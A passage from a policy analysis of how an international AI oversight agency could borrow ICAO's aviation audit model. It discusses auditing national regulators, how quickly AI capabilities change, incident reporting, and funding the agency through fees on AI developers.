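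The small number of AI developers also changes which states have an interest in paying for audits. In aviation, almost every member has airports to audit and citizens who travel through other members' airports, so each state both undergoes audits and benefits from them. According to Curl, only about 45 companies can build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products. Most members of an AI agency would be paying to inspect a few other states, which would also be the largest contributors. ICAO could leave nine dangerous states out of its first audit cycle and still call it a success, but an AI agency would lose much of its purpose if one of those few states refused to be audited.

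This concentration could make the work easier, however, because it is cheaper to follow 45 companies, or the few governments that regulate them, than to send teams to 190 countries. The advantage may not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many more companies can soon afford to build models as capable as last year's, even if only a few may be able to afford the newest ones.

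AI also changes much faster than airport security. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

ICAO's timetable looks very slow compared with that pace. A state can take 120 days after a security audit to receive the report and send back its plan, and by then the horizon would have more than doubled. In the first cycle, ICAO returned after two years, in which time the horizon would grow about a hundredfold. In the second cycle, a state could wait six years for its next audit. METR's measure covers mostly software tasks and does not show how dangerous a model is, and the pace may change. But an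 auditor's finding about what a particular model can do would be out of date long before ICAO's procedure ended.

### Auditing regulators and leaving the models to them

The best reply to these objections is that an AI agency could audit national regulators, as ICAO audits aviation authorities, and leave the testing of AI models to them. Trager and colleagues recommend this approach. National regulators would deal with the companies and pass on only what the agency needed, so fewer foreigners would see commercial secrets.

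Auditing regulators would also make the pace of AI less of a problem. A regulator's legal power to stop a release, its number of qualified staff and its access to the models do not change every few months. The critical elements that ICAO checks, such as legislation, training and the state's own inspections, would need little adaptation. A regulator's testing methods could still go out of date within a year, so the agency would have to audit more often than ICAO does.

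An international AI agency could probably afford to audit the governments that oversee the leading developers every year, and the rest less often. A security audit in ICAO's first cycle cost roughly $80,000 to $97,000, including the time of lent experts. Even if an audit of an AI regulator cost five times as much, 30 a year, enough for that schedule, would cost $12 million to $15 million. That would leave plenty of the $100 million in the hypothetical case for assistance, standards and some technical staff.

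But such audits can miss a lot. ICAO's members complained that its security audits revealed too little about what happened at airports. An AI regulator could likewise have excellent laws and a full set of procedures while accepting whatever the companies told it. Komaitis fears that governments will depend on the companies in this way for the evidence they need to regulate them.

The agency would therefore need to watch a regulator test a model, or repeat a sample of its tests, much as ICAO combines its review of a state's oversight with checks at an airport. This would take some evaluators, though far fewer than testing every model. The agency would also need technical knowledge to set standards. Trager and colleagues give the example of a rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. As methods improve, developers can do more with the same computation, and an agency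 that does not know how much more will set the limit in the wrong place.

The agency could get some of the information from incident reports between audits. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that aviation is most useful to AI as a model for reporting incidents, and draws on the idea that reports should be separate from legal liability and that independent bodies should investigate. A reporting system would cost less than frequent inspections, and the agency could use the reports to decide which regulator to visit next, but companies would have to be willing or required to report.

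Komaitis prefers a network of expert bodies with different tasks, like the organizations that run the internet, to a central agency. Each government could then pay for its own part. Curl reported in 2024 that Britain's AI safety institute had £100 million and its American counterpart $10 million. The British figure alone exceeds the hypothetical agency's annual request, which suggests that governments find money for AI oversight more easily when they control it. A network would do less for countries that cannot afford an institute, and nobody would be responsible for checking whether a rich country's institute was any good.

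### Charging the developers

An AI agency could also get money from AI companies. ICAO's appeal to the aviation industry at first raised nothing for its security plan, but the AI agency's fees could be compulsory. Curl suggests that states could pass laws requiring the leading AI companies to undergo audits by the agency, which would charge about $200,000 per audit. Auditing 45 companies once a year would raise $9 million annually, which Curl rounds to about $10 million.

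That would cover less than a tenth of the hypothetical $100 million budget, but it might pay for most of the 30 audits of regulators. The companies could afford much more. Curl notes that American public companies spend an average of $2.2 million each to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on financial reporting. If each of the 45 companies paid that much, the agency would have $99 million a year, almost its whole budget.

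The case for a fee is that the companies create the risk and profit from the product. They also have a reason to want common rules, which would save them from adapting each product to every country's law. A fee set by law would not depend on a minister's changing priorities or on whether the issue had recently been in the news. The United States may be moving in this direction at home. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA, which supervises American brokers and is funded mainly by fees from the firms it oversees.

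An agency might go easy on the companies whose fees pay its staff. *The Open-Weight Paradox* already counts capture by industry among the risks, and fees would increase that risk. With only 45 payers, a merger or a bankruptcy would also cause a noticeable budget shortfall. The fees would still depend on governments, since each would have to pass a law and keep it in force. A country that wanted to attract AI companies might be slow to pass one.

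Governments could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting the fees and passing them to the agency, so that no company paid its auditor directly. The fee could depend on a company's size or computing power, but not on what the auditors found. ICAO likewise kept its donors' payments separate from its audit findings.

An AI agency could also charge states according to the size of their AI industries. Curl points to the International Maritime Organization, which bases its members' dues on the tonnage of their merchant fleets. The AI agency could base its dues on computing capacity, perhaps using the register of specialised chips that Trager and colleagues suggest. Very few countries would then pay most of the bill, so Curl's advice to cap each member's share would be important.
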